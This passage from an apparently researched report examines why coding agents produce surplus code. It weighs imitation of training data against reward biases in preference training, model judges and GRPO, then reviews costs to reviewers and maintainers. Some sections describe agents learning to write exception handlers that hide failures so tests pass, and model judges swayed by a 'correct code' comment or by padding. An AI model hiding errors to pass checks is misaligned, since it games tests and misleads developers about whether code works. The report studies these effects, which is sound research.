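Java is more closely associated with layered business software than Python is. If models copied that style along with the language, their Java should look more excessive, relative to human code, than their Python. The large GitHub comparison by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo found little difference, with models' functions averaging 55% of the human length in Java and 52% in Python. However, function length doesn't show whether models added extra classes.

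Models might instead carry Java habits into Python. Mao and colleagues found slightly deeper inheritance in model-written Python classes, which fits this idea, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it.

### Ordinary human code is much less redundant

The main problem with the imitation argument is that agents write more redundant code than the people they supposedly copy. Agents have a verbosity score of 0.44 in SlopCodeBench, but a model that copied the average human project in the benchmark's baseline would score about 0.19.

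Copying a few bad projects wouldn't be enough to bring a model's score to 0.44. Suppose part of its style came from ordinary projects, which score 0.19, and the rest from code in which 60% of the lines were redundant. The redundant code would have to supply 61% of the style, since 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.19 = 0.44. Few human projects score as high as 0.44, let alone 0.60.

The training data also can't explain why GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score falls at a higher reasoning setting. Imitation may still affect what a model writes by default, but more reasoning evidently changes the result.

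This objection is weaker for needless abstraction, because the verbosity score misses most of the interfaces and factories that the imitation argument is meant to explain. Training sets also include abandoned experiments and homework, which the human baseline does not. The objection mainly shows that imitating typical projects can't explain the repetition in agents' code.

### Models may copy a particular kind of code

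A defender of the imitation argument can reply that models don't learn equally from all public code. Model developers filter it, and some filters favour the features that programmers complain about in model-written code.

*Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a ByteDance code model, prints the prompt used to score GitHub files. Under its criteria, a file scores higher if it has comments, docstrings, and classes or functions, and if its code is "not overly simplistic". It also scores higher if its functions or classes are easy to reuse in other projects. For a file that only one project will ever use, this last criterion comes close to rewarding speculative generality.

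But the developers removed only about the lowest-scoring 10% of files, so the filter can't have changed the overall style much. The prompt also penalises repeated code and overly long functions, the faults that SlopCodeBench finds in agents' programs.

Rewriting training code can change its style more than filtering can. Fujii and colleagues' style rewrite added docstrings, type hints and error handling, and divided code into smaller functions. A second rewrite turned "trivial snippets", such as basic arithmetic, into more instructive examples. A file containing only the shop's two-line `average` might well have counted as a trivial snippet.

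Together, the two rewrites improved results on short programming problems by about 14 points, so developers have a reason to train on rewritten code even if it makes models more verbose. But Fujii and colleagues did not measure verbosity. Before rewriting the code, they used a filter that penalised wordy comments.

This reply is most convincing for comments, docstrings and error handlers. Tutorials could also explain needless classes, since a lesson on factories may well use one for a toy problem that doesn't need it. This is a guess, because none of the studies cited here counts such lessons in a training set. If tutorials are the source, though, models are copying teaching code rather than enterprise code.

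### Models may copy structure without its reasons

Another reply is that the original code was sensible, but the model never saw the other code that justified its design. Suppose a company's project has an interface for averages and separate files for the mean, the median and a weighted average. A model that sees only the interface and the file for the mean could learn that an interface with one class behind it is a normal way to calculate a mean.

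Some training does separate files from their projects. Seed-Coder's developers used individual files in the main stage of pretraining and added whole projects only later. Fujii and colleagues noticed that models trained on their style-rewritten files called functions or imported libraries that didn't exist, possibly because the files lacked context. They then made each training example self-contained.

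Even a whole repository may not contain the reason for a layer, such as a contract with a customer or an agreement between teams. This could explain how models learn bad habits from ordinary projects, because a structure that is useful in the project is needless in the model's answer. It explains duplication less well, since copying a rule into two places is poor design in most projects too.

Showing the model more context when it writes code may not undo the habit. In ParanoiaEval, agents could read the project's files but still took many pointless precautions.

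### An experiment that could settle it

Fujii and colleagues' method could test the argument directly. They further trained several copies of the same model, each on different code data, and kept the other data, the amount of training and the settings the same.

Researchers could test imitation by having a model rewrite each program in a collection of working programs twice, once as plainly as possible and once with the layers, options and guards of business software. Both versions would have to pass the same tests. The researchers would train one copy of a base model on the plain versions and another on the layered ones, then give both copies identical post-training. Before and after post-training, both copies would solve small tasks with clearly stated requirements. The researchers would apply the deletion test to the correct solutions and count the classes, options and guards that aren't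 needed to meet the requirements.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model trained on layered code adds more surplus, both before and after post-training | Imitation causes at least part of the excess |
| It adds more before post-training, but the difference then disappears | Models copy the style, but post-training overrides it |
| Both models add little before post-training and much more afterwards | Post-training is the main cause |
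| Both models add a lot from the start | The cause is something they share, such as the base model's earlier training |

A third copy of the model could be trained on the layered programs together with the requirements that justify each layer. If it added fewer layers to small tasks than the copy trained on the code alone, the missing requirements would be part of the problem.

An easier first test is already possible because Fujii and colleagues have published their trained models. Researchers could give the same small tasks to the models trained on code from before and after the style rewrite, and count the docstrings, handlers and helper functions in their correct answers. This would show whether training on documented, modular code makes models write longer programs for small tasks, but not how much business software the leading models were trained on.

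## The argument that training rewards elaborate code

The later stages of training might explain why coding agents write more redundant code than the people they learned from, which imitation doesn't explain. In these stages, developers reward some answers more than others. If elaborate code earns higher rewards, a model will learn to write it even if it was rare in the pretraining data.

Training could reward elaborate code through raters and model judges who prefer elaborate answers, or through tests that check only whether the code works. Preference training clearly made models' prose longer, but the evidence that it did the same to their code is mixed. Test-based rewards could explain why models write error handlers that hide failures, though this is still conjecture.

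### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The preference argument has four steps:

1. Raters and model judges prefer longer, more heavily commented code when the quality is the same.
2. Reward models learn this preference from their judgements.
3. Further training amplifies it, because the language model learns to write whatever scores highest.
4. The effect reaches code as well as prose.

The preference doesn't have to be strong. Developers often train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. If answers *A* and *B* have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that a rater prefers *A* is

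*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra line of code adds 0.01 to the score. Two equally good programs of the same length each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one gains 60 surplus lines, its score rises by 0.6 and its chance rises to about 65%. The long averaging program in the shop example has 20 more lines than the short one, which would give it a 55% chance.

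A rater might never notice such a small bias, but training can turn it into a near certainty. A common method maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, then the ideal model under this objective gives *y* with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/λ)

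Singhal, Xu and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.04 in the standard experiments of *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either averaging program. The long one scores 0.2 higher, and 0.2/0.04 is 5, so its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The ideal model would write the long program 99% of the time, although raters prefer it only 55% of the time. With a penalty three times as strong, the ideal model would still write it 84% of the time. Real training moves toward this ideal but doesn't reach it.

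A fixed bonus per line is too simple a description of length bias, however. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward models' scores rose steadily with length for short chat replies, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. If code follows the same pattern, the bias would encourage padding in short programs without making long ones grow indefinitely.

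### Length in preference training for prose

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of preference training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and artificially generated preferences between chat replies. They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the rise in score remained.

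| Data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of the score gain not due to length | Win rate, normal training | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are how often simulated raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The formula worked about as well as the normal reward model in all three cases.

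Of the three, technical questions are the closest to programming, and length explained the smallest share of the gain there. But the answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they couldn't get much longer. The study also measured whole answers, so it doesn't show what happened to any code in them.

The reward models seem to have learned the bias from the preference data. Their scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers were not preferred more often, the correlation disappeared for general and technical questions but barely changed for chat. Balancing also lowered the reward model's accuracy on general questions from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, so it had learned very little about which answers people preferred once length was no longer a clue.

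Longer answers can be better, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. In the chat data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues used, the preferred reply was the longer one in 58% of test pairs, but some of those replies may have been more helpful. Singhal and colleagues also found that training a model for length changed other qualities of its answers. On general questions, the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the trained model had learned to be more descriptive.

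These experiments are good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument, at least for prose. But they used small models from 2023, and developers have since worked on ways to reduce length bias. Whether the argument applies to code depends mainly on how people and models judge code.

### Do model judges favour longer code?

A judge can reward surplus code because it prefers longer programs, or because the surplus makes a faulty program look correct. Both would encourage a model to write more code, but they need different remedies. Running the tests fixes the second problem, but a judge that prefers longer programs would still choose the longer of two that pass.

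Most of the evidence is about mistakes models make when judging code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct. They then added a function that the program never called, which left its behaviour unchanged. One such function had no consistent effect. With Python code, for example, it made GPT-4o judge more harshly and Gemini 2.0 Flash more leniently.

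Several unused functions had a clearer effect on Gemini, the only judge in this follow-up test:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs judged correct | Wrong programs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long. Gemini then accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect programs, so it didn't become better at telling them apart. If its verdict were used as the reward, a model could score higher by adding useless functions to a program that already worked. This is the best evidence in these studies that surplus code itself can raise a score.

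This is still weak evidence of a preference for length. Moon and colleagues point out that they couldn't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. They also asked only whether the code was correct, not which of two correct programs was better. Adding eight unrelated functions is cruder than adding an interface or a few guards. Adding one function, which is closer to ordinary surplus code, had no clear effect.

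The same study shows that a comment's content matters more than its presence. Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more of the correct ones (83%, up from 64%) but also more of the wrong ones (35%, up from 19%). Comments that described the wrong task or claimed the author was a beginner made it accept fewer of both. Using such a judge to assign rewards would favour confident comments over numerous ones.

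Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, also found that comments can mislead judges. They trained models on code without comments to choose the better of two programs. When the test code included comments, one model's accuracy at choosing the correct program fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The researchers suggest that good-looking comments can make faulty code seem right. But the comments may have confused these judges because they had seen none in training. A version of the second model trained on code with comments scored 60.5% when the test code included them. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the judges preferred the program with more comments.

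In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that model judges chose code less often when it was described as long. They gave three judges pairs of answers to programming tasks, one right and one wrong. They left the code unchanged but added a note describing the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise. On code-writing tasks, the note reduced how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer from about 58% to 29%, and how often Qwen3-4B did from about 46% to 39%. A GPT model also chose the first answer less often with the note, even when that answer was correct.

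A different note described the first answer as giving detailed step-by-step reasoning and the second as giving only a conclusion. This made all three judges more likely to choose the first, and raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's share to about 71%. Both notes suggest a longer answer, so the judges' choices probably depended on how the notes described the extra material. Neither note made the code longer, so the experiment can't show how the judges would respond to code with 20 surplus lines.

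### What experienced developers prefer

If human raters dislike unnecessary code, preference training should reduce it. Experienced developers do seem to dislike it when they can recognise it. They preferred smaller repairs in the bug-fixing study by Zhu and colleagues, and in ParanoiaEval they were about half as likely to accept an agent's work unchanged if it included needless precautions.

In both studies, the developers had information showing which work was unnecessary. A rater in preference training may see only a request and two answers, so the same developer could reward a defensive check that they would delete from their own project. None of the studies cited here tests this directly.

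Developers disagree on questions that the facts don't settle. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. In 765 of the pairs, one program had few comments and the other had many. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

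When two experts rated the same pair of programs, one lightly and one heavily commented, their ratings differed by 1.93 points on average, almost exactly the 1.94 expected if both had chosen numbers at random. For pairs that differed in how much the code was divided into functions and classes, the average difference was 1.81. There was therefore little agreement for a reward model to learn. A slight average preference for comments could still have an effect, since training can amplify a 55% preference.

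Models and experts also disagreed, but Mokhova and colleagues measured how much they disagreed, not in which direction, so the result doesn't show that models prefer more comments than people do.

A model's stated preference doesn't reliably predict how it judges code. Researchers asked models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that matched the descriptions. The two choices agreed only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers who want a model judge that favours concise code therefore can't rely on what the model says it prefers.

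The researchers read 20 of GPT-5 mini's disagreements with experts about efficiency and found that it sometimes chose a slow program because it looked simple. In one example, the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred a short function to one that also calculated extra coefficients, on the grounds that the task needed only the divisor. A programmer would make the same objection to the `decimals` option. A few examples can't establish a general preference for simplicity, but they count against the idea that every model judge favors elaborate code.

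### Preference data that models help to create

Preference data may favour longer code even without biased raters. Careful human ratings are expensive. In the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, developers took an average of 7.8 minutes each to compare two programs, and using three developers cost about $6.10 per pair. Their majority verdict on correctness was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best model, but a model costs far less.

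The same researchers therefore generated preference data automatically. In one method, a small model wrote a program, a larger model criticised and rewrote it, and the researchers recorded the rewrite as the better version. The larger model revised and extended 82% of the first attempts. In the other method, they took code changes from real projects and treated the later version as better.

Both methods could train a reward model to favor longer code as well as better code. A critic that looks for faults is probably more likely to add a missing check than to remove a needless one, and projects tend to grow over time. The researchers removed comments from the rewritten programs, partly because comments barely affect quality, but extra checks and classes would remain. Testing for this bias would require measuring how often the preferred program is longer and whether the additions were necessary.

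### When only tests count

A test-based reward doesn't penalize surplus lines, so a model's habit of writing elaborate code can survive training even if nobody likes such code. But for training to make the model write more, surplus code must sometimes increase the chance of passing.

An exception handler can do this. Suppose each product in the shop stores its ratings under the name `ratings`, but the model writes `rating` by mistake:

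```python
def page_rating(product):
    try:
        return average(product.rating)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Every call to this function causes an error, which the handler hides by giving the product a rating of 0.0. A test that opens the page of a new product and expects 0.0 would have failed because of the error, but it now passes even though the function never reads any ratings.

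Training could reinforce the habit of adding error handlers even if they rarely turn a failure into a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's programs crash in 10% of tests and that a fallback value happens to satisfy the test in three out of ten crashes. Adding a handler everywhere would raise the pass rate from 90% to 93%. The handlers wouldn't change the results of the other tests unless one of them expects an error, so some handlers would increase the reward and the rest would usually leave it unchanged.

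The strength of this incentive depends on the tests. A second test with ratings of 4 and 5 would expose the mistake in `page_rating`, with or without the handler. If the reward requires every test to pass, adding the handler would then not increase it. A test that checks whether invalid input raises an error would fail if the handler returned 0.0 instead.

Karpathy (2025) made a well-known complaint about this kind of code, writing in a post on 9 October 2025 that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He blamed reinforcement learning and jokingly called for better rewards for exceptions. But he began by saying he didn't know what the AI companies were doing in training, so the post is an experienced observer's conjecture. Other programmers have conjectured, more specifically, that training penalises crashes and failed tests because they are easy to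 detect, while a plausible wrong value often goes unnoticed.

*QiMeng-PRepair* gives the argument some indirect support. It found that rewarding only correct repairs increased over-editing, which shows that a test-based reward can lead to larger changes, but not that the model had learned to hide errors. Kadam describes models that learned to write trivial code when training rewarded a single automated measure of quality. Optimisation can therefore make code too simple as well as too elaborate, depending on what the reward leaves out.

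A test-based reward could also encourage comments and duplication. Some of the models that Pan and colleagues tested solved fewer problems when they couldn't write comments. Those models would get a higher reward for writing comments, even ones no reader needs, because the comments help them find the answer. Duplication could be rewarded because changing a shared function can break tests that already pass, whereas adding a second copy usually can't.

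The two kinds of reward should therefore encourage different surplus:

| Surplus | Reward from raters or model judges | Reward from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Narrating comments | Higher if comments make the code look careful | Higher if writing them helps the model solve the task |
| Needless classes and options | Higher if they look professional | Usually no effect |
| Handlers that return a fallback value | Higher if they look safe | Higher if the fallback satisfies a test |
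| Duplicated code | Higher for length, lower if the judge notices | Higher if sharing code risks breaking a test |

Researchers could check these predictions from the two arguments by training copies of one model with different rewards. Needless classes would be the most informative surplus to count, because a test-based reward gives a model little reason to add them.

### The length flaw in GRPO

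Some training methods have contained a more technical bias towards long answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. An answer's *advantage* is

*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

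Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in an answer with advantage *A* and length *n* has weight *A*/*n*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division favours long wrong answers.

Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.0025 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer less strongly. If both answers were correct and had an advantage of +1, the tokens would receive positive amounts of the same sizes, and training would favour the short answer.

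Liu, Chen and colleagues also found this division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, an older method whose standard formula doesn't include it. When they removed it from GRPO, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training, and the model did about as well on mathematics problems. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that this correction and a similar one remove only part of the bias.

Other experiments fit this explanation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct answers favours shorter outputs, while training only on wrong answers favours longer ones. Difficult tasks should therefore push most strongly towards longer outputs. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for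 Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) concludes that, in models that process images and text, hard training questions make outputs longer until the model can solve most of them.

Among programs that pass their tests, GRPO favours the shorter ones, so this flaw does not directly explain surplus in working code. It could still affect working code if a model learns a general habit of writing at length from its failures, because the model writes each attempt without information about whether it will pass. That is most likely when training tasks are so hard that most attempts fail.

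GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a program passes, training reinforces a needless class as much as the code that solves the problem. If it fails, training discourages both equally. As with silent forks, this has no effect on average if the class is unrelated to success. But if a model's successful attempts tend to contain more classes, training will reinforce the classes even if they didn't contribute to the success.

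### Does longer reasoning lead to longer code?

The length in GRPO's formula includes a reasoning model's reasoning as well as its final program. A bias towards length could therefore make the model reason for longer without lengthening its code. Liu, Chen and colleagues experimented on mathematics problems, where the final answer is often only a number, so their results can't show what would happen to a program.

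Kadam reviewed research up to October 2026 and found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Kadam considers both preference training and the GRPO flaw plausible contributors to verbosity, but notes that neither original study examined code quality.

In SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have lower verbosity scores at higher effort, which hints that training doesn't reward elaborate code. However, the effort setting changes how much a trained model reasons when someone uses it. A model may have learned wasteful habits from its rewards and still use the extra reasoning to find a simpler design.

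Researchers could test the link by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one with GRPO's division by length and one without it. They would count the tokens in the reasoning and in the code separately, and compare only programs that pass the same thorough tests. If the division lengthened the reasoning but not the code, the GRPO flaw would not explain over-engineering. If it lengthened both, they would still need the deletion test to tell whether the extra code was unnecessary.

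## What excess code costs reviewers, maintainers and inference budgets

After a model writes surplus code, reviewers have to read it, maintainers have to work around it, and whoever pays for a coding agent pays again each time a model rereads it.

The effect of excess code on reviewers and maintainers is hard to isolate because most studies measure AI use in general. Review takes longer in firms that have adopted agents, but longer pull requests explain little of the increase. Some agents do worse when they build on their own code instead of human code, but the length and complexity of the agents' code don't predict when this happens. The cost of the extra tokens is easy to calculate and usually small.

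### What reviewers have to read

A reviewer has to read 22 lines instead of two in the long version of the shop's averaging code. The developers in ParanoiaEval and in the study by Zhu and colleagues disliked this kind of extra code, but their ratings don't show how much reviewing time it adds.

Surplus code can also lead to an extra round of review. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by agents and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one, and they accepted only 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

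Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection, but the code quality option covered both verbose code and code that broke the project's conventions, so the study can't show how many rejections were for surplus code. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have trimmed the code after the first comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Review times in firms that adopted agents

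Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. They compared how firms changed after adopting AI coding tools with how other firms changed over the same period (difference-in-differences). In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents led to 30% more added lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but had no clear effect on the number of finished tasks.

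Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from a November revision that covers 655 firms:

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

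These are effects of using agents in general, but we can use them to check roughly whether longer pull requests are the cause. If lines rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grows by only about 6% (1.44/1.357 = 1.06). The August figures give almost the same result. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the August version, also reports that pull requests stayed the same size while requests for changes nearly doubled. Reviewers must therefore be spending more time on code of about the same length, perhaps because it is harder to follow or has more faults.

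Surplus code could still be part of the problem, because firms seem to write more code for the same amount of finished work. Lines of code per finished task rose by about 27% (1.44/1.137 = 1.27), and the August version found no sign that the average task had become bigger. Some of the extra code may be needless classes and guards, but it could also include useful tests, abandoned attempts and code that developers rewrote after review.

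The extra review time may be worthwhile. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which Woodruff takes as evidence that reviewers are catching the agents' mistakes. But firms can't easily add more reviewers, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

### What practitioners say about review

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, then used a language model to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100. Some practitioners complain that agents write code faster than people can review it. Others think agents can take over the reviewing, and some worry that developers will stop understanding their own systems.

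The researchers used these arguments to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its central claim is that agents can help or harm a project, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review. The theory can help researchers decide what to measure, but it is based on opinions, so it can't show how much surplus code costs.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed GitHub pull requests and found that, in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the human rate of about 14%. However, in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. By comparison, 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent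 reviewer, and less if not.

When nobody reviews a pull request, surplus code costs reviewers nothing, but all of it reaches the maintainers.

### CodeThread: building on agents' code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces CodeThread, a method for testing whether agents' code is harder to extend. It turns one benchmark task into two:

1. The researchers take a real bug report or feature request, with the project's code from before the change. They delete the bodies of the functions involved but keep their names and parameters.
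2. An agent rewrites the missing functions from a detailed description. The researchers keep the result only if it passes the tests for existing behaviour and doesn't already solve the original request.
3. The same agent then tackles the original request twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human version.

The tests and the second task are the same in both cases, so any consistent difference must come from who wrote the first version. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when agents built on their own code instead of human code. It includes only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version.

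| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The results for the two small benchmarks mean little, since each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual comes from a single task. Over all 406 tasks, three of the models did worse on their own code, while GPT-5 solved 187 tasks either way.

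The average drop also varied by type of task. It was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

### What predicted the failures

Across all the models, agents solved 454 tasks from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of them that starting point was the human code. Each agent ran only once per task and starting point, so some of these differences are due to luck.

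The researchers used the 405 cases with complete data to test which features predicted that the human version would be the successful one. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it favours the human version.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version has more lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's first version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
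| Agent's first version has higher Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Agent's first version handles inputs or errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Second change is longer when built on the agent's code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Other models often solve the task | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

None of the usual measures of the first version predicted the outcome. The clearest predictor in the code itself was a difference in input checks or error handling. The second change may be longer because the agent was struggling with the task.

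In the shop, such a difference could be as small as this:

```python
# Human version
def stars(rating):
    return rating["stars"]

# Agent's version
def stars(rating):
    return rating.get("stars", 0)
```

If a rating has no stars, the human version raises an error and the agent's version returns 0. Every rating in the shop has stars, so both pass the same tests. Suppose the shop later imports ratings from another site and asks an agent to skip any without stars. The agent writes a loop that skips a rating when `stars` raises an error. This loop works with the human version, but with the agent's version it skips nothing, and every missing rating counts as zero.

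In this example, the later failure is linked to surplus code, because the fallback in the second function is an unnecessary guard when the agent writes it. The study's category for input checks and error handling is broader, and also includes cases where the agent left out a check that the human code had or raised a different type of error. The result therefore shows that changes in these areas can cause trouble later, but not that extra guards are the usual cause.

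These differences explain only some of the failures. The researchers had a model examine 262 cases in which the agent succeeded only on the human code and the two first versions differed in more than style. The model traced the failed test to the original difference in 54 cases (21%). The cause of most of the others is unknown.

The results for length are also less reassuring than they look, because the intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The design left little room for over-engineering. Agents filled in existing functions from instructions that listed the steps to follow, so they had no reason to invent a factory or a new set of classes. CodeThread therefore provides little evidence about the effects of needless architecture.

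### Churn and reverts after merging

Studies of merged code could capture costs that take longer to appear, but they rarely separate surplus code from other code. *Not All Agents Are Equal*, which found that revert rates differ between agents and are not generally higher than for people, also measures churn. It counts the commits that touch a pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after merging, and divides them by the number of lines the pull request changed:

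churn = 100 × follow-up commits / changed lines

By this measure, Claude Code's pull requests needed less follow-up work than human ones, with a median churn of 0.5 compared with 5.3. But padding a pull request with extra code lowers its churn. A 50-line pull request with one follow-up commit has a churn of 2, but if an agent writes the same feature in 500 lines and it still needs one follow-up commit, the churn is 0.2.

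Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so this effect could account for nearly all of the difference. The number of follow-up commits, not divided by size, was only negligibly lower for Claude Code than for people. So this study offers no evidence that agents' code needs more follow-up work, but it doesn't show that it needs much less either.

Other studies track how long lines of code last before somebody changes or deletes them, and their results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites one study in which human lines lasted longer than agents' lines and another in which both lasted about equally long. To find out why the results differ, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways.

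For Devin, an agent that works largely without supervision, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 cross-project analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. That fell to 3 of 22 once they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, about as many as randomly shuffled labels produced. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code, and the choice of method mainly affected how much longer.

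The choice of files can also distort the comparison. In an earlier analysis of the same data, 34% of the human lines but fewer than 4% of the agents' lines were in folders for copied-in or automatically generated code. When every line counted equally, the share of human lines that were later changed was 30% without those folders and 50% with them, but that increase is weak evidence of how well people write code.

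Even a perfect measure of how long code survives wouldn't show the burden of surplus code. `AverageCalculator` could count as durable because nobody needed to touch it for years. A maintainer who deleted it to simplify the program would improve the project, but the code would then count as short-lived.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also used difference-in-differences, in this case to study what happens when a project adopts Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. The study compared 806 GitHub projects that had Cursor settings files with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

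In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the increase disappeared after two months. Code analyser warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. The analysis adjusts for codebase size, so having more code doesn't fully explain them.

He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and complexity later added fewer lines, and concluded that declining quality slows development. This fits the idea that surplus code makes later work harder, but a branch raises complexity equally whether it is needless or serves a useful feature. Duplication, the study's closest measure of surplus code, rose by only 7%, which could be due to chance. Lines added are also a poor measure of speed here, because a team that stopped padding its code would seem to slow down.

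The study measures the effect of adopting Cursor, not the effect of surplus code. It can't show how much each project used the agent, and the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

### Paying for the same code again

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. When a model works as an agent, the same text is charged for repeatedly, because the model has to process the whole session so far, including any file it has opened, each time it chooses its next action. Many providers cache text the model has just processed and charge less when the model reads it again.

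Suppose an agent adds 1,000 surplus lines to a project, at about ten tokens per line. As assumed prices, let the model cost $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read and $0.50 per million read from the cache. If *S* is the number of surplus tokens, *k* the number of later sessions that open the code, and *n* the number of times the model processes it in each session, then

cost = *S* × (writing price + *k* × (reading price + (*n* − 1) × cache price))

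With 40 readings per session, the costs are:

| | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code once | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Rereading it in one session | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| Rereading it in 100 sessions | $24.50 | $200.00 |

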